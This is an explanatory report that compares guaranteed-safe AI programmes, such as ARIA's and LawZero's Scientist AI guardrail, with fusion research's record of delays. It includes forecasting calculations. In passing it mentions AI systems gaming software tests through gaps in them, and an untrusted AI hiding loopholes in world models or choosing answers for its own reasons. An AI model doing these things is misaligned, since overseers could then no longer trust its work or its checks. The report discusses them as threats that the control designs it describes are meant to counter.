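| Machine learning | A dedicated team, with £18 million | Cancelled, and the money moved to tooling |
| Tooling | Language, software and proof checker for models of physical systems | The same, for a wider range of systems and for use by many AI agents at once |
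| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| How it would reduce AI risk | International agreement to use gatekeepers | Making society more resilient to attack |

Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She chose to start with cybersecurity because AI is making attackers more capable and verified software has a good record. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components withstood attacks by experts on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The work of proving software correct grew too quickly with the size of the software, but AI may now be able to do most of that work.

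ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes the work as a series of eight-week sprints, so teams can keep adjusting how much they attempt.

The programme's core mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit for checking AI, and it is still due to finish at the end of 2027. The existing tooling teams kept the same contracts, funding and objectives. Ammann still wants to model physical systems and hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

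The stated reasons concern the speed of AI and the state of politics. ARIA did not report that a proof had failed or that a world model was impossible. But the programme has not fully tested its original claims about physical systems, because it cancelled both stages that would have done so. Cybersecurity is a useful field with a more immediate need, and success there would support the first of Dalrymple's three answers more than the other two.

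### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal would also put one AI system in charge of checking another, but it relies more on prediction than on proof. Scientist AI would understand the world without having preferences about what should happen. LawZero's design principle is that the two can be separated, however deep the understanding. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, describes Scientist AI's first job as a guardrail. It would monitor other companies' AI agents, estimate the probability that each action would cause harm, and block any action whose probability of harm exceeded a threshold.

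Dalrymple and colleagues outline how Bengio's approach, Scientist AI, would produce such estimates. Most machine-learning systems settle on one explanation of their data and can be confidently wrong in a new situation. Scientist AI would instead weigh many theories by how well each explains the evidence.

As an invented example, suppose two theories fit what the system knows about a chemical process. The first has a weight of 90 per cent and implies a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. The second has a weight of 10 per cent and implies a one-in-five chance. The combined estimate is

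0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the action. A system that trusted only the leading theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed it.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a complicated world, because there are too many theories. Bengio would train a large neural network to approximate it. In principle, the approximation approaches the correct answer as the network grows and trains for longer, and researchers can estimate the remaining error by sampling. This guarantee is weaker than the proof for the tank, because it describes what happens as computing keeps increasing, while any real guardrail has to use a network of limited size and training. The guarantee also helps only if the theories the network covers include one close to the truth.

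LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported in July 2026 that LawZero had produced a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a monitor with no goals of its own. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

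So far, LawZero has research papers, a safety case and the means to train larger models. The safety case can show that the design makes sense if its assumptions hold, but measuring how often the guardrail misses a harmful action or blocks a harmless one requires a working version. Be Giant's claim that LawZero will put AI "under human control" for the first time goes well beyond this evidence.

### Proofs written by AI

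By contrast, AI's ability to write proofs has improved very quickly. Finding a proof means searching among strings of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking a proof is easy, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker only 300 lines long. They also explain that splitting a proof into smaller goals shrinks the search. If each symbol has two possible values, a proof of 40 symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two proofs of 20 symbols have about two million between them.

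The checker is also useful for training models. Dalrymple pointed out in the 2025 interview that an AI can pass software tests by exploiting gaps in them, but a proof has to hold in every case. Developers can therefore use the checker, instead of a person, to mark a huge number of a model's attempts during training.

In 2020 an AI system proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection, and in 2022 another proved 82.6 per cent. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported similar progress with software. When people supplied a program and its specification, AI proved that the program met the specification in 96 per cent of cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When people supplied only the specification and AI wrote the program and the proof, it succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

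The results of 2026 were much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announces a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff completed it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

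In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro suspected that automated proof was on the verge of a revolution and hoped that AI would soon be able to verify code. They turned out to be right about proof in general within three years. Dalrymple's decision not to fund special proof-writing models also looks sound. These mathematical results remove much of the doubt about whether AI can find very long proofs, but they do not directly measure performance on large, untidy software, which ARIA's cybersecurity projects will test.

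### Models and specifications of open environments

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a proof of it needs no description of the physical world. A safety guarantee for an AI system may need a long specification and a very large model. Dalrymple and colleagues list possible applications, and the amount that somebody has to describe grows quickly from one to the next:

| Task | What to specify | What to model |
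|---|---|---|
| Translating software | The new program does the same as the old one, without certain security flaws | Valid inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Screening DNA orders | Refuse sequences that could help to make a pathogen | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Medical diagnosis | Correct diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and its environment |
| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems | The climate under every intervention considered |

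Most of the results are near the top of this table. Researchers have proved translations correct for some simple kinds of program. Engineers build world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating conditions. They also routinely write specifications such as collision avoidance. Even in software, a model can leave out something important. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware they run on.

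Dalrymple's original criteria for ARIA's applications excluded the hardest cases. A problem was suitable only if scientists already understood it in principle, could measure it in enough detail and could predict it without small errors growing out of control. This was sensible for a short programme, but it means that a successful demonstration on a power grid would have been limited evidence about an AI system that advises millions of people.

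Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them, as was done for customers' water use in the tank model. This works for the tank because no amount of water use can make it overflow. For an AI adviser, a range that covered everything people might do would include someone misusing almost any advice, so the system could be proved safe only if it said very little. A narrower range would allow more useful advice, but the proof would not cover people who behaved outside it.

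Specifications have a similar problem. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a sample rule that an AI controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The formula is short because it contains the term "Harmed", which somebody still has to define. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a convenient substitute can stop matching real harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. Even with unlimited data, different sets of preferences can explain the same human choices, so learning the definition from those choices is not a complete answer.

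ARIA's tooling teams are doing theoretical work on these problems. They want a common language for systems that combine software with physics, and that combine known probabilities with uncertainty that can't be quantified. ARIA intends its theory projects to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. In May 2026, Ammann still described this definition as a goal of the programme.

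Ammann also recognises that models and specifications matter more as proof tools improve. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. For subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, her thesis aims for scientific models that are easier to combine and inspect, not for certified AI control. She suggests that verification there may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

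## Whether these programmes resemble fusion

ARIA's programme and LawZero are too young to have a record of missed dates like fusion's, so anyone who compares them with fusion has to argue that they will probably suffer a similar delay because they share the features that accompanied fusion's. This argument needs four premises.

1. Some measure of progress keeps improving.
2. That measure leaves out the hardest requirements.
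3. Nobody has yet had a practical benefit.
4. The target dates or the aims keep moving.

The argument as set out here, including the matching of parts of these programmes to parts of fusion, is this report's own interpretation. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critics whose objections fit it best, argue from the difficulty of modelling the world and do not base their case on fusion. Published comparisons with older technologies tend to concern AI alignment as a whole, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes the comparison with steam power. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares progress in alignment with progress in other large efforts after a similar amount of work. By that standard, ARIA's programme has barely started. Its £59 million (roughly $80 million) is about what the world's fusion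 programmes spent every two weeks in 2012.

### How well the premises hold

Automated proof has clearly improved, but most of the improvement came from commercial AI laboratories rather than the programmes. ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning work for this reason. Its decision is an important difference from fusion, where plasma machines took most of the money and materials research got little. ARIA moved its £18 million from the part that was improving quickly to the tools for modelling and specification.

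The premise about what the measure omits seems sound at first. AI scored best at verifying software when people supplied the specification. Those scores do not measure whether a specification captures what people want, or how accurately a model describes a power grid.

Whether practical benefits are absent depends on whether one counts only these programmes or formal verification as a whole. Neither programme has yet deployed a gatekeeper or guardrail. Formal verification in general has been useful in a few demanding areas, such as spacecraft software, but it has stayed rare. In a blog post, Cook recalls that many people in the 1980s believed programs could not get much bigger without formal proof. Programs kept growing, and in 1996 the computer scientist Tony Hoare asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had been wrong. Cook finds that the question still stands twenty years later.

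This older record is the best evidence for the resemblance. Alan Turing proved a program correct in 1949, two years before Lyman Spitzer began work on fusion. The methods improved for decades, but formal proof stayed rare, largely because testing was cheaper and usually good enough, much as cheap oil reduced the demand for fusion. Steve Omohundro argues that AI will change this. Ordinary users will seldom notice if a program fails on one input in a billion, but an attacker can search for that input.

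These programmes only partly fit fusion's pattern of receding dates. ARIA changed its aims but not its end date. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that their approach would "soon" be technically feasible, which is too vague to calculate any rate of delay.

So the premises alone do not settle the matter. Five further questions do more to decide how close the resemblance is.

### Proof search and plasma performance

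If the programmes resemble fusion, proof search corresponds to plasma performance, and world models and specifications correspond to materials and tritium. A safety guarantee requires all three, but the impressive results show progress only in proof search.

Dickson's 2024 objections support this view. He argues that proofs deal with symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check ruled out certain software faults, but it could not rule out a broken transistor or a bad landing. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40 per cent.

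Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus was harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a good model would need data about its starting state, and Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Finally, a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has no easy way to know that it describes the actual machine.

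Hatfield-Dodds made a more general objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that someone who proves an AI system safe relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches reality, so the problem has only "moved around". He says that requiring DNA machines to prove their products safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, still wants verification to be one part of a portfolio.

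Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A proof is still valid if the model allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for some things that could not. For DNA, she suggested checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, and banning the sequence if so. This would be far easier than simulating a body, but it would also ban some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had mentioned others.

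Omohundro's reply was that engineers should design systems whose safety is easy to prove. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k, and the weight is a distance x from its resting point, its total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Without friction or outside forces, E stays constant. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, which limits x to at most √(2E/k). With one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, we can tell that the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point without calculating its path. Omohundro doubts that such proofs will work for large neural networks, so he would put a simple checker between the network and the world. For instance, a DNA machine could reject any sequence that a safety board had not approved.

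That proposal is much more practical than the one Hatfield-Dodds attacked, but it leaves the biological judgements to the board. This is useful because the board's members already make such judgements, but it does not give them a better way to make them. Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers build safely by following design rules. Another critic answered that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow the rules and still make it collapse. This objection is serious because the designer in these schemes may be an AI that nobody trusts.

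The two sides disagree less about the extremes than their language suggests. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software. They mainly disagree about physical systems in between, such as mechanical locks. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that by the end of 2026 nobody would have made at least three copies of a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it could not be picked. If someone does, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. At those odds, the bet was worth taking if the co-author thought the chance of winning was above 9 per cent, so accepting it did not show much confidence.

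Software provides some direct evidence that specifications are a weak point. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptography library. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The firm was in a public quarrel with the library's developer, and three bugs are a very small sample. But they show how code can match its specification exactly and still be wrong.

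The comparison with fusion therefore fits the most ambitious plans best. Many useful verification tasks have a short specification and a simple environment, and a team can choose to work on those, whereas engineers designing a D-T plant cannot avoid neutrons.

### ARIA's change of aim

Fusion programmes mostly kept their goal and moved the date, whereas ARIA kept its date, the end of 2027, and changed what it would deliver. It no longer has a date for the AI controller for a power grid or supply chain, which was supposed to show that the idea worked in the physical world. That goal is closer to abandoned than receding, although Ammann hopes to return to such systems.

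There is a good case that this was sensible adaptation. ARIA announced the change two years before its deadline, gave reasons, and moved the money. In ARIA's interview about the decision, Dalrymple said that AI might change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner. He also said that work on information technology gives much faster feedback. The new thesis keeps one of the old standards, that a suitable application should eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

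Faster AI only partly explains the change. If AI is getting better at modelling and proof, a demonstration on a power grid should have become easier, yet ARIA dropped it. Lack of time is a reasonable explanation, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that apart from ARIA avoiding the programme's hardest test.

The new aims are also easier to meet. In 2024 Dalrymple named three claims by sceptics and planned a demonstration to refute each. Ammann defines success as producing credible demonstrations on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible, and she intends to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". Recalibrating makes sense when AI is changing so quickly, but it also lets the programme adjust its target to whatever it can reach. Reaching a gain above 1 was meaningful for the National Ignition Facility because that standard had stayed the same through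 ten years of failure.

On present evidence, adaptation is the better description, because ARIA has made one major change and the reasons it gave for that change are real. A second change of aim before the end of 2027 would be much harder to defend, as would a final report that counted proofs without showing that anyone had used the verified software or tried to break it.

### What a partial result is worth

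Verified software can be useful long before anyone can verify a whole AI system, whereas a fusion plant that returns 90 per cent of the electricity it uses has none to sell. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over private wires, and the move to the internet exposed them to attack. A firewall that resisted attack would be valuable even if ARIA achieved nothing else.

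*Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (Paulson, 2025) gives simpler examples. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts a list in the right order, and use ordinary tests to check that it runs fast enough. Engineers still test seL4, a verified operating-system core, when they build it into a larger system, but according to Paulson they do not find bugs in the verified parts. Paulson created the proof software behind seL4, so he has an interest in its reputation, and the libcrux dispute suggests that not every verified product is as reliable.

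Security has its own version of the half-built power plant, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. The chance that at least one part has such a flaw is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89 per cent. If engineers verify five parts perfectly, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Verifying the other five takes it to zero. The first half of the work removes 22 percentage points of risk and the second half removes 67. Partial verification helps, but by less than its share of the work. Choosing a part that all traffic has to pass through, such as a firewall, is a good way to get more from it.

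These results also may not serve the original aim. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Software written to a specification will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will still want the riskier systems. Restricting AI to a tool that only answers questions does not remove the danger either, because someone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

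Supporters answer that security and AI safety overlap, since a company's care with a powerful model achieves little if thieves can copy the model and remove its safeguards. That is a good reason to fund secure software, but it does not show that a gatekeeper could keep a superhuman AI within limits. The National Ignition Facility is a close parallel in fusion, because it is useful to the weapons programme but is not close to being a power plant. ARIA's programme will probably produce something of value by 2027, and people could easily mistake that for progress towards controlling a superhuman AI.

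### Whether AI labour removes the bottleneck

Fusion researchers never had a cheap supply of expert labour, and supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect to have one. How much it helps depends on which parts of the job it speeds up. If AI does a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes

(1 − p) + p/k

of the original time. Suppose proof search is 80 per cent of the work and AI makes it 100 times faster. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.008, or about 21 per cent of the time, so it is finished nearly five times as fast. Making proof search a million times faster would add almost nothing, since the other 20 per cent would still remain. That remainder consists of modelling, specification and human review.

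Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with the rest. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing models of the kind these proofs require. He thought that adding many more workers of ordinary expert ability would not be enough, and that waiting for superhuman AI would defeat the purpose. His argument is now weaker in one respect, because AI has improved faster than ARIA expected and can already do large amounts of expert-level work in mathematics and programming.

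Ammann expects AI to help with modelling as well. It could suggest changes to a model, search scientific papers, and show people surprising consequences of a draft specification before anyone relies on it. That would reduce the modelling work, which proof scores do not measure. But she does not want AI to do all the modelling, because an untrustworthy AI could then build loopholes into the model.

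A proof checker can catch a bad proof whoever wrote it, but no comparable tool catches a bad specification. Ammann suggests limiting what an untrusted AI can hide in an answer by demanding a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI must then give that answer or decline, so it cannot choose between answers for reasons of its own. But there is seldom only one correct specification of safety, so people still have to judge what the AI proposes.

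Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as unresolved. How much AI can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and ARIA has not yet decided whether to assume that the best models will remain reasonably easy to steer until 2030. The thesis also lists Dickson's worry about matching a proof to the right machine as an open problem.

Some of the remaining work also takes place outside a computer. AI can design an experiment in minutes, but it cannot make a patient respond to a drug sooner or make a rare fault occur on a power grid. Materials scientists in fusion face the same limit when they wait for neutrons to damage steel. Purely digital systems mostly avoid this limit, which is another reason to expect quicker results from ARIA's cybersecurity projects than from a return to physical systems. AI labour should make the neglected work on physical systems cheaper, but that work is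 still likely to be slow.

### The deadline

A fusion plant that opens in 2060 instead of 2040 can still sell electricity for decades, but a method for controlling the first superhuman AI systems loses much of its value if it arrives after them. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) presents its proposals in the context of a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought human-level AI was likely by 2027 and would probably lead to superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029.

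Delays that would hardly matter in fusion are serious against those dates, because a programme with only a year or two to spare would be too late even at the better slip rates in fusion's record. ARIA's deadline is a little over a year away. At a slip rate of 0.5, the toolkit would be ready around the start of 2029, and at 0.7, the ignition facility's rate, in the middle of 2030. ARIA has not shown any such slippage, and Aschenbrenner's dates may be wrong.

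The international agreement in the 2024 plan would have addressed this by giving researchers up to 15 years, until about 2039, to finish the work. Without a timely agreement, the programme no longer has the extra time that made a slow method acceptable, and its research has to keep pace with AI development.

Late failures are also more dangerous than they were in fusion. The steam-engine essay describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later inventors could learn from mistakes like that. Fusion researchers could also try again after a failed shot or a withdrawn claim, because neither did lasting harm. In the essay's thought experiment, the first mistake in building such a vehicle is fatal. People may be in that position if a gatekeeper fails while controlling a superhuman AI. A verified firewall can fail in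 a test without much harm, so it is a far better place to discover which assumptions are wrong.

The deadline matters more for some results than for others. Secure power grids and water systems would be worth having before or after superhuman AI arrives, and more so if many people can use AI to attack them. That supports ARIA's choice of cybersecurity. A general method for guaranteeing the behaviour of powerful AI in the physical world is the part of the agenda most like fusion, and it would lose the most value if it were delayed as fusion has been.

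### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation of fusion's delay implies something different about these programmes, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation of fusion's delay | What it predicts for these programmes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The physics was harder than forecasters thought | Models of physical systems keep failing in unexpected ways, even when the proofs are correct | Several models stay within their stated error rates through a year or more of real use |
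| Money was short | Progress follows funding, and projects stall after cuts | Well-funded teams still fail to produce usable models and specifications |
| Everyone waited for one large project | Delays to ARIA's common modelling language hold up the teams that need it | Teams deliver verified systems with existing tools |
| Engineers neglected materials and fuel | Proof scores rise while verified systems fail through bad specifications, hardware and assumptions | Attackers rarely find faults of these kinds in systems that people use |

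A little evidence already exists on three of these. Dalrymple expected to turn down every applicant for the £18 million, so money was not the main constraint there. ARIA funds its application teams to use current methods while the theorists develop the common language. A delay in the language should therefore not stop all of those teams, whereas a delay to ITER stops everyone waiting for its results. The libcrux bugs fit the prediction about neglected work, though they are too few to establish it.

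ARIA says each team in its cybersecurity projects has to state its assumptions and the attacks it expects, and a separate team then tries to break the verified system. If ARIA publishes whether each successful attack exploited the code, the proof, the specification or an assumption about the system's surroundings, outsiders will be able to see which part of the problem is holding the work back.

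## How far one precedent should move a forecast

Even if a young programme closely resembled fusion, forecasters would still have to decide how much to lower their estimate of its chances. A record with no successes allows only limited calculation, which can easily produce a precise-looking but almost meaningless answer.

### The no-success rule

The simplest forecast uses one fact, that people have tried for T years and have not succeeded. The chance that they succeed in the next t years is then

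t/(T + t)

Under the rule in Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), a goal that people have pursued for T years without success has an even chance of taking at least T more. They derive it from Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials. The answer from Laplace's rule depends on what counts as a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if a decade is one trial, but 11/21 if each year is. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, which is also what the new rule gives.

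Fusion research is about 75 years old, so the chance of a working power plant in the next ten years is 10/(75 + 10), or 12 per cent. ARIA's programme is about 2.5 years old, so the same rule gives it a 10/(2.5 + 10), or 80 per cent, chance of reaching its goal in that time. The second figure is not credible, because at the end of 1953, when American fusion research was also about 2.5 years old, the rule would have given an 80 per cent chance of a power plant by the end of 1963.

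The rule assumes that success is possible, that its chance is the same every year, and that the forecaster knows nothing else about how long it should take. It also adds one imaginary success to the record, which makes very long waits unlikely from the start. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it therefore performs badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The physicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula in 1993 by arguing that people are unlikely to observe something at a special moment in its life. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this argument gives no information about how long a thing will last once its age is known, so the forecast depends on what people already knew about typical durations. In 1996 Gott's rule gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, a 10 per cent chance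 of winning it by 2005. Assuming they had the same chance each year as about 30 other teams raises the figure to 26 per cent, and they won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second calculation used relevant information that the first left out.

### Adding a guess about difficulty

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adds such information by asking how likely success was in the first year of serious work. Laplace's rule implies 50 per cent, which is absurd for an ambitious technology. If the chance was instead one in X, the chance of success in the next t years becomes

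t/(X + T + t − 1)

For AGI, Davidson favours a first-year chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and finds anything above one in 50 hard to justify. Similar values for a general method of guaranteeing the behaviour of powerful AI give very different results from the simple rule:

| Assumed first-year chance | Next ten years, programme aged 2.5 | Next ten years, fusion aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
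| None (simple rule) | 80% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 16% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |

In the last row, 75 years of failure barely change the forecast, because anyone who expected the work to take centuries has learned little from them. The forecast for a young programme depends almost entirely on the starting guess.

The result also depends on the starting date. If we count from Turing's 1949 proof that a program was correct, formal verification is 77 years old, and the simple rule gives 11 per cent instead of 80.

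### Effort in place of years

Years are also a poor measure of how hard people have tried. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which opens with fusion as an example, measures difficulty by the resources needed for a solution. The simple rule for the chance of success then becomes new effort divided by the sum of past and new effort.

In today's money, the world spent about $2.8 billion on fusion in 2012 and, by a rough estimate, about the same each year between 1978 and 1998. If spending held at that rate from 1976 to now, fusion has had 50 years' worth of effort, ignoring earlier spending. The $14.2 billion that companies have raised since 2021 adds about five more. Another decade at the old rate gives 10/65, or 15 per cent. But companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and adding public money brings the current pace to about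 three times the old rate. A decade at that pace gives 30/85, or 35 per cent. That is probably too high, because companies have not spent everything they raised and they often duplicate each other's work.

In another model from the same analysis, every doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success, up to some maximum difficulty. The faster decade then has a 19 per cent chance of success if fusion needs at most ten times the effort so far, and a 9 per cent chance if it needs at most a hundred times. The same record and spending can therefore support any estimate from 9 to 35 per cent.

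A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard (Wu, 2026, *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*). Since tokamaks received most of the money for magnetic fusion, fusion's record is better evidence about tokamaks than about fusion in general.

### An unfinished case, chosen for its delay

Fusion has not failed, but its wait is already at least 75 years, and nobody knows how much longer it will be. Statisticians call such a case censored and have to treat it differently from a finished one. In an invented example, two programmes delivered after 4 and 30 years, and a third is still running after 75. Leaving out the third gives an average wait of 17 years, and treating it as finished today gives 36, but both are too low. If the chance of success is constant over time, the standard method divides the total time, 109 years, by the two successes, which gives about 55.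 Counting the third as a permanent failure would overstate the wait.

Selection is a bigger problem, because people cite fusion for its famous delay. If five of 20 ambitious programmes were still unfinished after 75 years, a programme picked at random would be unfinished a quarter of the time, but someone looking for a notorious delay would pick an unfinished one every time. A letter in Inference contrasts fusion's seventy years with the four years between the discovery of fission and the first reactor. Bhabha reasoned from fission in 1955 and was far too hopeful about fusion, while a forecaster who reasons only from fusion risks being too pessimistic.

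### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a resemblance to fusion should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme starts with a 30 per cent chance of delivering in time. It shows a fusion-like pattern: its headline measure improves, the hardest parts go unmeasured, and it has no product. Assume that 80 per cent of programmes that will not deliver in time show this pattern, as do 40 per cent of those that will.

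1. The starting odds of success are 30 to 70, or 0.43.
2. The pattern is twice as likely in a programme that will not deliver in time, so the odds halve to 0.21.
3. Odds of 0.21 are a probability of 0.21/1.21, or about 18 per cent.

The result would be 8 per cent if the pattern were five times as likely in programmes that miss their deadline as in those that meet it, and 26 per cent if it were only 1.2 times as likely.

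Fusion alone is not enough to estimate this ratio, which also depends on how many successful programmes once looked the same. Most of them probably did, since nearly every programme starts with improving measurements and nothing to sell. The National Ignition Facility missed its deadline but reached an energy gain above 1 ten years later. Better proofs and the lack of a product therefore justify a ratio only a little above 1. Repeated delays to the same milestone would justify a larger ratio, but ARIA has no record of such delays.

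A forecaster could also count fusion twice. If the 30 per cent came from 20 comparable programmes, six of which delivered in time, adding fusion as a twenty-first that did not would lower the figure only to 29 per cent.

### A comparison that aged badly

In November 2021 two writers used fusion to argue that AGI was far away. Bill Bennett's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* (2021) grouped AGI with fusion and driverless cars as things that would not happen soon. GreaterWrong (2021) credits *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* to Logan Zoellner and dates it to 11 November. Zoellner argued that physicists fully understood the laws behind fusion, that scientists agreed on a design that would work, and that an international consortium had tens of billions of dollars to build it. Zoellner saw no agreed theory of AGI and no design that most experts expected to work at any scale,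 and put the cost of the largest AGI projects at tens of millions. The essay concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion, and probably much further away.

Several replies challenged the premises. One denied that scientists agreed tokamaks would provide useful energy, and said ITER's cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spent on computing hardware over a similar period. Another cited a railway with a three-metre gauge that Germany planned in the 1930s. Nobody built it, although it needed no dramatic new technology, whereas people have since landed on the Moon.

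Thirteen months after the post, the National Ignition Facility passed a scientific gain of 1. According to the physics blog Of Particular Significance (2022), the researchers were then ten times ahead of where they had been in 2019. But even the facility's record shot of 2025 released fusion energy equal to only a few per cent of the electricity it drew.

AI progressed much faster, and within five years of the post, AI agents had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. Neither AGI in this sense nor commercial fusion has arrived, so events have not strictly refuted Zoellner. But AI has come much closer to its goal than Zoellner's argument gave reason to expect.

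Zoellner's argument failed as a method because it assumed that a known theory and an agreed design bring a technology sooner, yet its only example was fusion, which had both and was still slow. AI developers made progress without a full theory, partly because they could run many experiments quickly and keep adding computing power. Davidson's estimates from the same year did better by counting effort. They put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4 per cent if each calendar year counted as a trial, and at 15 per cent if each increase in computing power did. Both now look too low, but counting computing power moved the estimate in the right direction. It would repeat Zoellner's mistake to argue that guaranteed safe AI must be slow because fusion was slow.

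### Ranking alignment by person-years

Another way to estimate difficulty is to compare the work done on AI alignment with the work that other problems took. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science), to impossible. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong tries to put numbers on it:

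| Problem | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The essay's author guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done, and concludes that it is harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. Those figures imply a total of between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, and the low end is within the steam-engine range. Language models produced most of the underlying estimates, and two of the models consistently disagreed about how much work has gone into alignment so far. The guess about how much is done matters even more, and it can't be derived from a count of person-years.

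The effort spent on a problem also differs from its difficulty. P versus NP has taken the least work of the four and is still open, perhaps because few people are able to work on it. Readers of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagreed about what Olah's scale measures. One took it to mean total person-hours, while another thought it should include the difficulty of having only one try.

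### Believing a date and funding the work

Deciding whether to believe a programme's date is separate from deciding whether to fund the programme. Someone who plans to rely on the result, such as a regulator, needs it to be likely. The regulator needs another plan whether the chance of success is 30 per cent or 18 per cent, so the comparison with fusion does not change the regulator's decision.

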